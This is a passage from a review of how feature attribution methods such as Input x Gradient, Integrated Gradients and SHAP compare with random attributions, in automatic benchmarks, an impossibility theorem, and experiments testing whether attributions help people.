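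The setup put Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP at a disadvantage compared with Input x Gradient. The scores were meant to show why Gemma preferred its answer to the runner-up. For Input x Gradient, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh subtracted the runner-up's scores from those of the chosen answer. For the other two methods, they first scaled both sets of scores to the same vector length. If one set is exactly double the other, the difference after scaling is zero for every token and carries no information. They also used only five integration steps for Integrated Gradients, far below the recommended 20 to 300.

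Huang and Chan measured the bias that their correction removes. On film reviews, the uncorrected test kept an average of 80 tokens for random scores and about 20 for Input x Gradient and Integrated Gradients. The random scores did better, 0.13 to 0.09, on how well the kept tokens preserved the model's output.

Once every method kept the same expected share of the text, both real methods did better than random on this measure, for versions of Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When Huang and Chan removed high-scoring tokens instead, the advantage was less consistent. It disappeared on one model, and on the other, random scores did slightly better on both film-review datasets. Most of the advantage over random appeared only when the test kept or removed more than half the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods put the top few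 words in the wrong order.

Long prompts allow a different test, in which the researcher knows where the answer is. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) hides an invented password in a long, irrelevant passage and asks the model to repeat it. For seven existing methods, the paper measures how much of the total score goes to the relevant tokens, which are the instructions, the sentence with the password and the question.

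The paper's "random guess" baseline gives every token the same score. Equal scores are a fair substitute for random ones here because the test uses only average shares. With Llama-2 and a 1,000-token prompt, the relevant tokens received 12.2% of the total score under Input x Gradient and 17.7% under TokenSHAP, another Shapley estimator, compared with 7.5% under equal scores. At 4,000 tokens, their share was 1.7% under Input x Gradient, slightly below the 1.9% under equal scores, while TokenSHAP still gave them 5.2%.

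These low shares exaggerate the failure. In a 4,000-token input, only about 75 tokens are relevant, so even small scores for the rest add up. A method that scored relevant tokens ten times as high as irrelevant ones on average would still give the relevant tokens only 16% of the total. TokenSHAP's 5.2% share means it scored relevant tokens about three times as high as irrelevant ones. The test also assumes that the irrelevant passage has no influence on the output, but a model may need some of that passage's tokens, such as punctuation, to process the text.

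Input x Gradient did much better in a second experiment in the same paper. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and had newer models answer multiple-choice questions about the documents. With 90% of the tokens removed, Qwen3-8B answered 36.0% of the questions correctly when Input x Gradient supplied the scores and 5.3% under the equal-score control. So the order of the scores was useful, even if too much of the total went to irrelevant tokens.

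### A tabular benchmark with known scores

*AGOP-IxG* also compares all three methods on artificial tables with 20 features and three classes. Each class has a formula that determines how strongly an example belongs to it. In the linear task, the formulas are weighted sums of five features. The sparse task uses expressions such as sin(x₀) + x₁², and the interaction task uses expressions that multiply features, such as x₀x₁ + x₂. The paper derives the true score of each feature from these formulas. It counts only examples that the model classified correctly, since a wrong prediction may rely on other features.

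One measure is the overlap between a method's top features and the true ones. Random scores would average 0.25 in the first two tasks, which have five true features each, and 0.30 in the third, which has six. All three methods beat that on every task. In the linear task, SHAP gave the 15 pure noise features 16% of the total attribution, Integrated Gradients 25% and Input x Gradient 30%, compared with 75% for random scores.

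The low overlaps in the other two tasks are partly due to the measure. In the sparse task, a class depends on only two or three features, so the rest of the true top five are features tied at zero, which even a perfect method would have to guess. The true scores in these tasks are also the Input x Gradient scores of the formula itself. SHAP still came closer to them than Input x Gradient did when applied to the trained network, probably because the network's gradients are noisier than the formula's.

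### The three methods against random

The Gemma results are averages over three editor models, and the random values for the tabular tasks follow from the number of features.

| Test | Better | Random | Input x Gradient | Integrated Gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area after retraining the last layer, ResNet-50 | Higher | 0 | 13.0 | 21.5 | 20.7 (expected gradients) |
| Same, Swin-T | Higher | 0 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 15.6 (expected gradients) |
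| SaCo, image transformers | Higher | 0 | – | 0.16 | – |
| Masking to change the answer, fine-tuned Gemma, short reviews | Lower | 45.0% | 41.0% | 45.1% | 45.0% (KernelSHAP) |
| Same, long reviews | Lower | 43.2% | 36.3% | 43.4% | 43.8% (KernelSHAP) |
| Same, news | Lower | 44.7% | 43.3% | 44.8% | 44.9% (KernelSHAP) |
| Instruction-following Gemma, short reviews | Lower | 44.6% | 43.2% | 44.7% | 43.7% (KernelSHAP) |
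| Same, long reviews | Lower | 45.8% | 41.6% | 43.5% | 43.5% (KernelSHAP) |
| Same, news | Lower | 43.1% | 43.4% | 43.2% | 42.9% (KernelSHAP) |
| Keeping high-scoring tokens, two models | Higher | 0.43, 0.37 | 0.50, 0.47 | 0.50, 0.46 | – |
| Removing high-scoring tokens, two models | Higher | 0.78, 0.50 | 0.88, 0.49 | 0.86, 0.50 | – |
| Hidden password, 1,000 tokens | Higher | 7.5% | 12.2% | – | 17.7% (TokenSHAP) |
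| Same, 4,000 tokens | Higher | 1.9% | 1.7% | – | 5.2% (TokenSHAP) |
| Overlap with true top features, linear task | Higher | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 (DeepSHAP) |
| Same, sparse task | Higher | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.52 (DeepSHAP) |
| Same, interaction task | Higher | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 (DeepSHAP) |

No method is best on every test. Input x Gradient is the best of the three on most of the Gemma tests and the worst on both image classifiers. The SHAP column combines four estimators, so it can't support a conclusion about SHAP in general. The methods beat random attributions most clearly on small networks trained on artificial tables, which are the least like the models people most want to explain.

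### Questions that complete methods can't answer

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* considers how a model's prediction changes when one feature changes slightly. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would improve the prediction, a problem called recourse. A hospital may want to know whether its model responds to a watermark on an X-ray. Better estimators or more integration steps would not help answer these questions.

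Two models with a single feature show the difficulty. The input is x = 2 and the reference input is 0.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | x/2 | 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x |
| Output at x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at x = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients and SHAP | 1 | 1 |
| Input x Gradient | 1 | −2 |
| Effect of raising x slightly | Output rises | Output falls |

Completeness forces the score to equal the difference between the two outputs, which is 1 for both models. Someone who sees only this score can't tell whether raising x would help. Input x Gradient isn't complete, and here it gets the direction right for both models.

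The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose a user applies any rule to an attribution in order to choose between two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling. Let specificity be the rule's probability of being right about the first kind and sensitivity its probability of being right about the second, each for the least favourable model. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

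A coin toss already reaches this limit with 0.5 + 0.5, and so does always answering "rising", with 1 + 0.

The proof needs four assumptions:

- The method is complete.
- The method is linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary around its current value, and at least some of the reference inputs lie outside the small range that the user is asking about.
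- The class of models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as networks built from ReLU units can.

Given these, one can always change the model somewhere between the input and the reference input to give the feature any chosen score, without changing the model's behaviour near the input. Model B is a simple example.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may rarely produce a model like B, so the paper also gives a result about averages. It takes the family f(x) = axⁿ − x, for a fixed n of at least 2, and draws a at random from a bell curve. At x = 1 and with suitable reference inputs, a complete and linear method's score gives the wrong sign for the slope for 25% to 50% of these models.

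The researchers also tested networks trained on eight standard tabular and image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained 20 examples. To get the right answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and ran the network again. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting which direction the output would move and whether it would change much at all. On simple tables, the gradient alone, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better. On images, every method was about as good as guessing, which is less surprising because the features were single pixels.

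The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where most methods give the right answer. The gradient is reliable for extremely small changes. The theorem also doesn't cover what happens when a feature moves all the way to its reference value. The score of 1 correctly predicts that the output of both models would fall by 1 if x became 0. Deletion tests make this kind of change, so the theorem is compatible with the successes in the earlier table.

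The paper recommends running the model repeatedly to answer questions about small changes. A lender who wants to know whether a higher credit score would help can raise the score in the input and look at the new output.

### Random search as a competitor

Running the model repeatedly also allows a much stronger baseline than random scores. In random search, the analyst draws many random sets of features, tests each one on the model and keeps the best. For the nap sentence, the analyst would need only 21 runs to test every pair of tokens and find the one that best preserves the prediction. Longer texts have too many sets to test them all, but the best of 1,000 random sets is typically in the top 0.1% of all possible sets.

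Hase and colleagues compared random search with LIME, Integrated Gradients and other methods on six text classification datasets, giving each method the same amount of computation. Each method looked for the words that preserved the model's confidence when kept, or lowered it most when removed. Only the researchers' own, more systematic search consistently beat random search, by up to 20.8 points. It starts from several random sets of words and improves them step by step. An attribution can therefore beat random scores and still be a poor use of computation for an analyst who only wants to find such words.

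The comparison gives search an advantage, because search optimises the quantity that the test measures. The sets it finds may change the output only because the model reacts oddly to incomplete text, in which case they don't show what the model relies on for the original text. Hase and colleagues reduced this risk by running the comparison on models trained with incomplete texts.

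## Testing whether real attributions help people more than random ones

To find out whether attributions help people, a researcher gives participants a task with right and wrong answers, shows some of them real attributions and others random ones, and compares how well they do. Participants might predict the model's output, in which case the right answer is whatever the model produces, even if the model is mistaken. They might instead accept or reject the model's outputs to catch errors, or make their own decision with the model's help.

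Overall accuracy can mislead when people can follow the model's advice. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, participants accept 75% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, so they are correct in 60 + 10 = 70 cases. A persuasive display raises those acceptance rates to 90% and 70%. They are now correct in 72 + 6 = 78 cases, but they catch only 6 of the model's 20 errors instead of 10. Any display that makes people trust the model could have this effect, even a random one. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes earlier research in which feature-based explanations tended to increase overreliance when the model was wrong. Researchers should therefore report results separately for the model's right and wrong outputs.

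### What each group is for

The experiment also needs a group that sees no attributions. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used the same three-condition design to test written explanations produced by a language model. The task was to judge how large a prediction error was, and every condition included the input features, SHAP scores and performance metrics. Accuracy was 45.0% without an explanation, 47.9% with the explanation written for that case, and 45.8% with an explanation written for a different case.

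| Comparison | What the difference measures | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real minus random (here, mismatched) | The content of the explanation | 2.1 points |
| Random minus none | The effect of showing any explanation | 0.8 points |
| Real minus none | Both effects together | 2.9 points |

None of these differences was statistically significant. With 240 responses each for the real and mismatched explanations, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Confidence was significantly higher with the real explanations than with none. The experiment didn't test whether the SHAP scores helped, because every condition included them.

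Showing people a random explanation can help or hinder them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed an experiment in which people tried to detect deception in texts. Heatmaps from LIME reliably improved their decisions, but so did heatmaps that highlighted words at random. Without the random group, the whole improvement would have been attributed to LIME. Highlighting any words may make people read more carefully.

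*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learned to predict an image classifier's decisions. The control group saw maps that highlight visually striking areas without using the classifier. They predicted its decisions less well than people who saw no explanation. A method could therefore beat an uninformative control without helping people, so such an experiment also needs a group that sees no explanations.

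That group should still see everything else a user would normally see, including the model's confidence. In one study covered by *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), explanations did not significantly improve performance compared with showing confidence scores alone.

### Setting up a fair comparison

The random attributions should look like the real ones, so researchers can make them by shuffling the method's own scores or using its scores for another text of equal length. Each participant should see only one kind, because seeing both would make the random ones easier to spot. Participants in the random group should also each get a different random draw.

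When participants have to predict a model's output, the explanation can reveal the answer. If green words count towards "positive" and red words count against it, participants can infer from a mostly green text that the output was "positive". Random colours don't reveal the output, so participants would predict better with real attributions even if they learned nothing about the model. In the *Sparks of Explainability* experiment, people saw explanations during a training phase. Testing them afterwards on new inputs without explanations avoids the problem.

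Feedback matters too, because people who are told whether each answer was right can learn to ignore a useless display. The 2025 meta-analysis *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* found ten studies that gave feedback in the main task, and only four of them included AI explanations.

Small differences require many answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between accuracies p₁ and p₂ at the 0.05 level, each group needs about

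n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent answers. For 55% and 60%, that is about 1,530 per group. Answers from the same person or about the same input aren't independent, so the real number is higher.

### Recognising a text from its top words

The clearest success for one of the three methods comes from *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024). They applied seven attribution methods and a random control to a BERT classifier, using 100 film reviews and 100 news articles that it had classified correctly. Crowd workers saw only the 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 highest-scoring words of each text, with dots replacing the rest. They judged whether a review was positive or negative, or chose an article's topic from four options, and could also answer "I don't know".

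This produced 4,000 tasks per dataset. Five workers did each task, and the experiment involved 400 workers in total. A text counted as recognised if the correct label got more votes than any other answer. The overall score is a weighted average of the recognition rates, with more weight on the harder tasks that showed fewer words.

| Method | Film reviews, overall | News, overall | Film reviews, 5 words | News, 5 words |
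|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 82.3 | 82.0 | 74 | 79 |
| Gradient alone | 79.5 | 72.9 | 75 | 65 |
| Attention, all layers | 78.5 | 76.9 | 66 | 73 |
| Attention, last layer | 66.9 | 72.8 | 53 | 56 |
| DeepLIFT | 53.5 | 68.1 | 52 | 61 |
| Input x Gradient | 52.1 | 71.5 | 46 | 61 |
| Random | 42.9 | 64.1 | 25 | 46 |
| LIME | 39.0 | 62.9 | 30 | 33 |

The two attention methods use the weights a transformer gives to each token when it processes the others. Lu and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients, the gradient alone and both attention methods did significantly better than random on both datasets, while Input x Gradient, DeepLIFT and LIME did not. They didn't test SHAP. The closest method they tested was DeepLIFT, which DeepSHAP builds on, but its result doesn't show how other SHAP estimators would perform.

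Input x Gradient's advantage over random attributions depended on how many words people saw. With five words, it beat random by 21 points on film reviews and 15 on news, or roughly three and two standard errors for 100 texts. With 40 words, it led by 1 point on news and trailed by 2 on film reviews. At that length, even random words often revealed the answer, especially for news, where workers recognised 73% of the articles.

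Showing more words could also hurt. With Integrated Gradients, workers recognised 28 of the film reviews from a shorter list of words but not from a longer one. In one negative review, the top 5 and top 10 words gave the right impression, but the longer lists misled people, possibly because they included "well".

A more basic limitation is that workers had to work out the text's correct label, not the classifier's reasoning. A program that ignored the classifier and picked words from a list of emotional terms might do very well on film reviews. The experiment shows that Integrated Gradients finds words that are informative to people, which is closer to showing that its attributions are plausible than that they help people understand a model.

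Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 400 workers, using texts the classifier had misclassified. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should tend to lead readers to the wrong label, so a high recognition rate is not clearly good here. Given five words from each misclassified news article, workers identified the correct topic for 50 of 100 texts when Integrated Gradients chose the words and for 15 when the words were random. The Integrated Gradients words pointed to the right topic even though the classifier had chosen another, so they might have done little to help a reader understand the error.

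### Choosing the more accurate model

SHAP did beat random scores in an earlier experiment, reported in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020). The 796 participants, recruited online, saw explanations from two models that predict Airbnb prices, one trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. They had to say which model would be more accurate in practice. The right answer was the New York model, because the test used New York listings.

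Each participant made ten such comparisons with one type of explanation, always shown in the same style of bar chart. The random scores came from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution. Besides SHAP, the researchers tested two simple linear regressions, ridge and lasso, which served as their own explanations. One version of the data had 19 numerical features, and the other, called sparse, had eight more features, most of them categories split into separate columns.

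| Explanation | Correct, 19 features | Correct, sparse data | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |

On the sparse data, people with SHAP scores were right 69.5% of the time and people with random scores 60.2%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. About half of the improvement over guessing therefore had nothing to do with SHAP. Dinu and colleagues suggest that participants with no useful information chose the model with the smaller displayed error, although they were told not to rely on it. That rule gives the right answer in five of the ten comparisons with 19 features and six of the ten with sparse data, which almost exactly matches the random group's accuracy.

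SHAP beat random scores by 9.3 points on the sparse data and by 3.1 points on the other version. Ridge regression did 13.5 points worse than random scores on the sparse data, so a real explanation can be worse than a meaningless one. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the random charts themselves helped or harmed.

The percentages alone also hide how much the comparisons differed in difficulty. To account for this, Dinu and colleagues fitted a model of the form

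P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b + c))

where a is the participant's ability, b is the easiness of the comparison, and c combines the effects of the explanation, the data and other factors. The standard deviation of b was at least 0.59, taking the lower end of its 95% interval. A change of that size would raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to 64%, and it was larger than nearly all of the estimated effects in c. With only ten comparisons per version of the data, a different set of listings could have changed the results considerably. The number of features shown, from 1 to 19, made no clear difference.

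### Accepting random highlights

People are poor at noticing that an explanation is random. *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments* (Rahimi and Jain, 2022) showed 56 people ten reviews, each with a sentiment model's classification. The survey highlighted the top five words by gradient in five of the reviews, and random words from outside the top five in the rest. Participants said whether the highlighted words strongly suggested the classification.

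On average, participants accepted 4.02 of the 5 explanations with real highlights (80%) and 2.59 of the 5 with random highlights (52%). The 28-point difference shows that the real highlights carried some information. But a person who sees a single convincing set of highlights can't conclude much from it, because about half of the random ones seemed convincing too.

Rahimi and Jain suspect that people who see a classification and some highlighted words invent a link between the two. The model was highly accurate, so participants may also have accepted highlights because they agreed with the classification. The survey covered only the plain gradient and ten reviews. Its altered highlights were also easier to reject than fair random draws, which would sometimes include the top words.

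### Why satisfaction is a poor outcome

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with placebos, which sound relevant but contain no useful information. Neither user satisfaction nor ratings of how well the explanations explained differed significantly between the two. A satisfaction survey can therefore fail to detect a placebo, although the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the ratings were equal.

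Opinions also depend on where people think an explanation comes from. In an experiment summarised by *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), placebo explanations reduced uncertainty and increased trust when people believed a human had written them, but not when they believed a machine had.

Optimising explanations for approval can make them less informative about the model. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, trained a program to predict how people would rate an explanation, then used it to adjust heatmaps. When they optimised for predicted ratings alone, the heatmaps began to highlight spurious regions and omit others. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) found a related problem without human participants. Training image classifiers so that their explanations matched the object's outline improved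 the match, but didn't reliably make the explanations more faithful.

This affects how much weight to give to *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), one of the more favourable recent studies. Their method, FeatureSHAP, estimates Shapley values for meaningful parts of a programming request, such as the task description or a constraint, instead of for single tokens. They showed six explained examples to 37 people familiar with AI coding tools, including 18 doctoral students, 8 master's students and 7 people working in industry.

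Participants gave the highlights a median rating of 4 out of 5, both for matching what they thought was important and for being useful. One participant said that seeing which part of the code the model had neglected would help them write a better prompt. Another worried that they might accept code that handled the highlighted requirements well and overlook mistakes in the rest.

These answers are good evidence that developers find grouped scores easy to read and can imagine using them. They don't show that developers accept fewer faulty programs, because the survey measured reported helpfulness and had no comparison group. People readily accepted random highlights in Rahimi and Jain's survey, so shuffled FeatureSHAP scores might also have received fairly high ratings.

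Vitale and colleagues compared FeatureSHAP with random scores in an automatic test. They inserted an irrelevant sentence into each request, for example one about zebras navigating caves. FeatureSHAP gave this sentence between 1% and 5% of the total score on average, compared with 15% to 19% for random scores. However, they kept only requests for which the insertion left the model's output unchanged. FeatureSHAP scores each part by how the output changes when that part is missing, so a score near zero largely follows from that selection.

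### Do automatic scores predict human results?

If automatic scores predicted how well people perform, researchers could run fewer experiments with people. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that the field relies heavily on such scores, while the evidence that explanations help users is mixed.

Lu and colleagues compared their human results with automatic metrics reported in earlier publications. Two of these metrics, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, had been applied to most of the same methods. Sufficiency is the fall in the model's confidence when it sees only the highest-scoring words, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence when those words are removed, so higher is better.

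| Method | Human score, film reviews | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 82.3 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Gradient alone | 79.5 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Attention, all layers | 78.5 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| DeepLIFT | 53.5 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Input x Gradient | 52.1 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Random | 42.9 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 39.0 | 0.06 | 0.32 |

LIME scores best on both automatic metrics but worst in the human evaluation. Across all seven rows, the rank correlation with the human scores is exactly zero for sufficiency and 0.13 for comprehensiveness. Without LIME, the correlations rise to 0.60 and 0.81, so the disagreement comes mostly from LIME. With so few methods, none of these correlations is reliable.

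Some other metrics agreed perfectly with the human ranking, but this is weak evidence. For instance, a version of the retraining test covered only three of the methods, and a random ordering of three has a one in six chance of matching.

Kazmierczak and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, using people's ratings rather than their performance. They had 24 people in India rate explanations that 20 methods, including SHAP and LIME, produced for image classifiers. Five people answered six questions about each of 21,100 explanations, which gave 633,000 ratings. The questions included whether the explanation matched how the rater would explain the class, and whether it was easy to understand.

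The researchers compared the ratings with a faithfulness metric that combines the effects of altering important and unimportant pixels. Across four ways of altering the pixels, the correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.11. Even at 0.11, faithfulness accounts for only about 1% of the variation in ratings, and the p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁷ only because there were so many explanations. Stability predicted the ratings better. Explanations that changed more when the researchers added noise to the image tended to get lower ratings, with a rank correlation of up to −0.33.

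Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that ratings and faithfulness metrics measure complementary things. This is reasonable, because a rater who sees only an image, a label and a heatmap can't tell what the classifier used. The weak correlation between the two therefore shows that faithful explanations don't look better to people, but not whether they help people perform better.

Ratings were also hard to predict for another type of explanation, the counterfactual, which describes a small change to the input that would change the output. For example, a different odour would make a model classify a poisonous mushroom as edible. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals on accuracy, plausibility, satisfaction and other qualities, and compared the ratings with seven automatic metrics,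 such as the number of features changed.

Over all three datasets, only one metric, which measures how much closer the changed example lies to its new class than to any other, correlated significantly with the combined rating, at 0.31. The other six correlations were between -0.1 and 0.1. People preferred explanations with fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, but for obesity levels they tended to prefer explanations whose changes were more varied and covered more of the features that SHAP scored highly. Pooling opposite preferences can produce a correlation near zero even if a metric matters on each dataset.

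Liedeker and colleagues then tried every combination of the seven metrics and several prediction models. Most combinations predicted ratings worse than guessing the average. With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. It therefore casts doubt on replacing human ratings with any single metric but provides little evidence about weaker relationships.

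### Why distance from random is a weaker substitute

A faithfulness metric runs the model on altered inputs, but the distance between real and random attributions is calculated from the two lists of scores alone. It is therefore even less directly related to how a person uses the attributions.

A method's distance from random attributions doesn't depend on the task, so it can't predict how the method's usefulness changes between tasks. For a film review, Input x Gradient gives the same scores, and therefore has the same distance from random scores, whether people see 5 words or 40. But in the experiment by Lu and colleagues, its lead over random attributions fell from 21 points with 5 words to −2 with 40.

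The reader's knowledge doesn't affect the distance either, but it can change how an explanation affects their trust in a model. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, showed 22 computer science students and 22 doctors invented heatmaps, each with an invented score for how faithful it was to the model. Participants said whether they would recommend the model. For chest X-rays, the doctors based their trust on whether the heatmap highlighted the medically relevant area, even when the faithfulness score was very low. The students tended to rely on the score instead.

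Han and colleagues checked that this wasn't just a difference between doctors and students. They taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male from female monarch butterflies. The students were now the experts and the doctors the non-experts, and the students trusted heatmaps that matched what they had learned. The results for non-experts were not all statistically significant, and the study measured trust rather than performance. Still, the same heatmap affected readers differently, even though its distance from random was the same for all of them.

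Normalised attributions use absolute scores, so reversing the signs of all the SHAP scores for the nap sentence would not change their distance from random. But on a coloured display, the two "great"s would then appear to count against "positive", which would mislead a developer looking for the classifier's fault.

Attributions that are farther from random may not even appeal to people more. Very concentrated scores are usually far from random ones, but in the ratings Kazmierczak and colleagues collected, more concentrated heatmaps were slightly less popular. Concentration had a correlation of about −0.13 with raters' answers on whether a heatmap matched their own explanation.

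### Screening methods before a study with people

Defenders of automated tests can accept all this and still use them for screening. If a method's scores are uninformative, any benefit to participants would come from the way the scores are displayed, so random scores would provide it too. On this view, the test only has to rule out methods with uninformative scores and doesn't have to predict which of the others people will find useful.

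The film-review results give this argument some support. A metric that ranks methods badly can still separate them into two groups. A pass mark of 0.29, the sufficiency of random scores, would accept Integrated Gradients, the gradient alone, attention over all layers, and LIME, and reject Input x Gradient and DeepLIFT. This agrees with the human results for every method except LIME. Choosing four of the six methods at random would do as well one time in five, so the evidence is suggestive at most. The sufficiency test also runs the model rather than measuring a distance between scores. None of these studies measured both distance from random and human performance on the same attributions.

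A distance test can also reject a good explanation, such as the flat attribution for a model that adds up equal features. A method should therefore not be dropped just because it fails on a few inputs.

Passing a screen based on distance alone is even weaker evidence. The maps that made people worse at predicting the image classifier highlighted visually striking areas, so they would probably be far from maps of independent random pixels. The screen would then let them through to the human study, but comparing them with input-only maps would catch the problem.

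The savings depend on who the participants are. Lu and colleagues paid each worker 330 yen, or 132,000 yen for the 400 workers in their main experiment. That is less than $1,000 at 2024 exchange rates, and it covered seven methods, a random control and two datasets. When ordinary readers can do the task, a researcher may as well test every method on people. Experts are much harder to recruit. Han and colleagues emailed all the doctors at one Boston hospital and all the radiologists at another, and got 22 participants. With so few people, each additional method leaves fewer answers for the others, so removing even one or two beforehand is worth the small effort of running the test.
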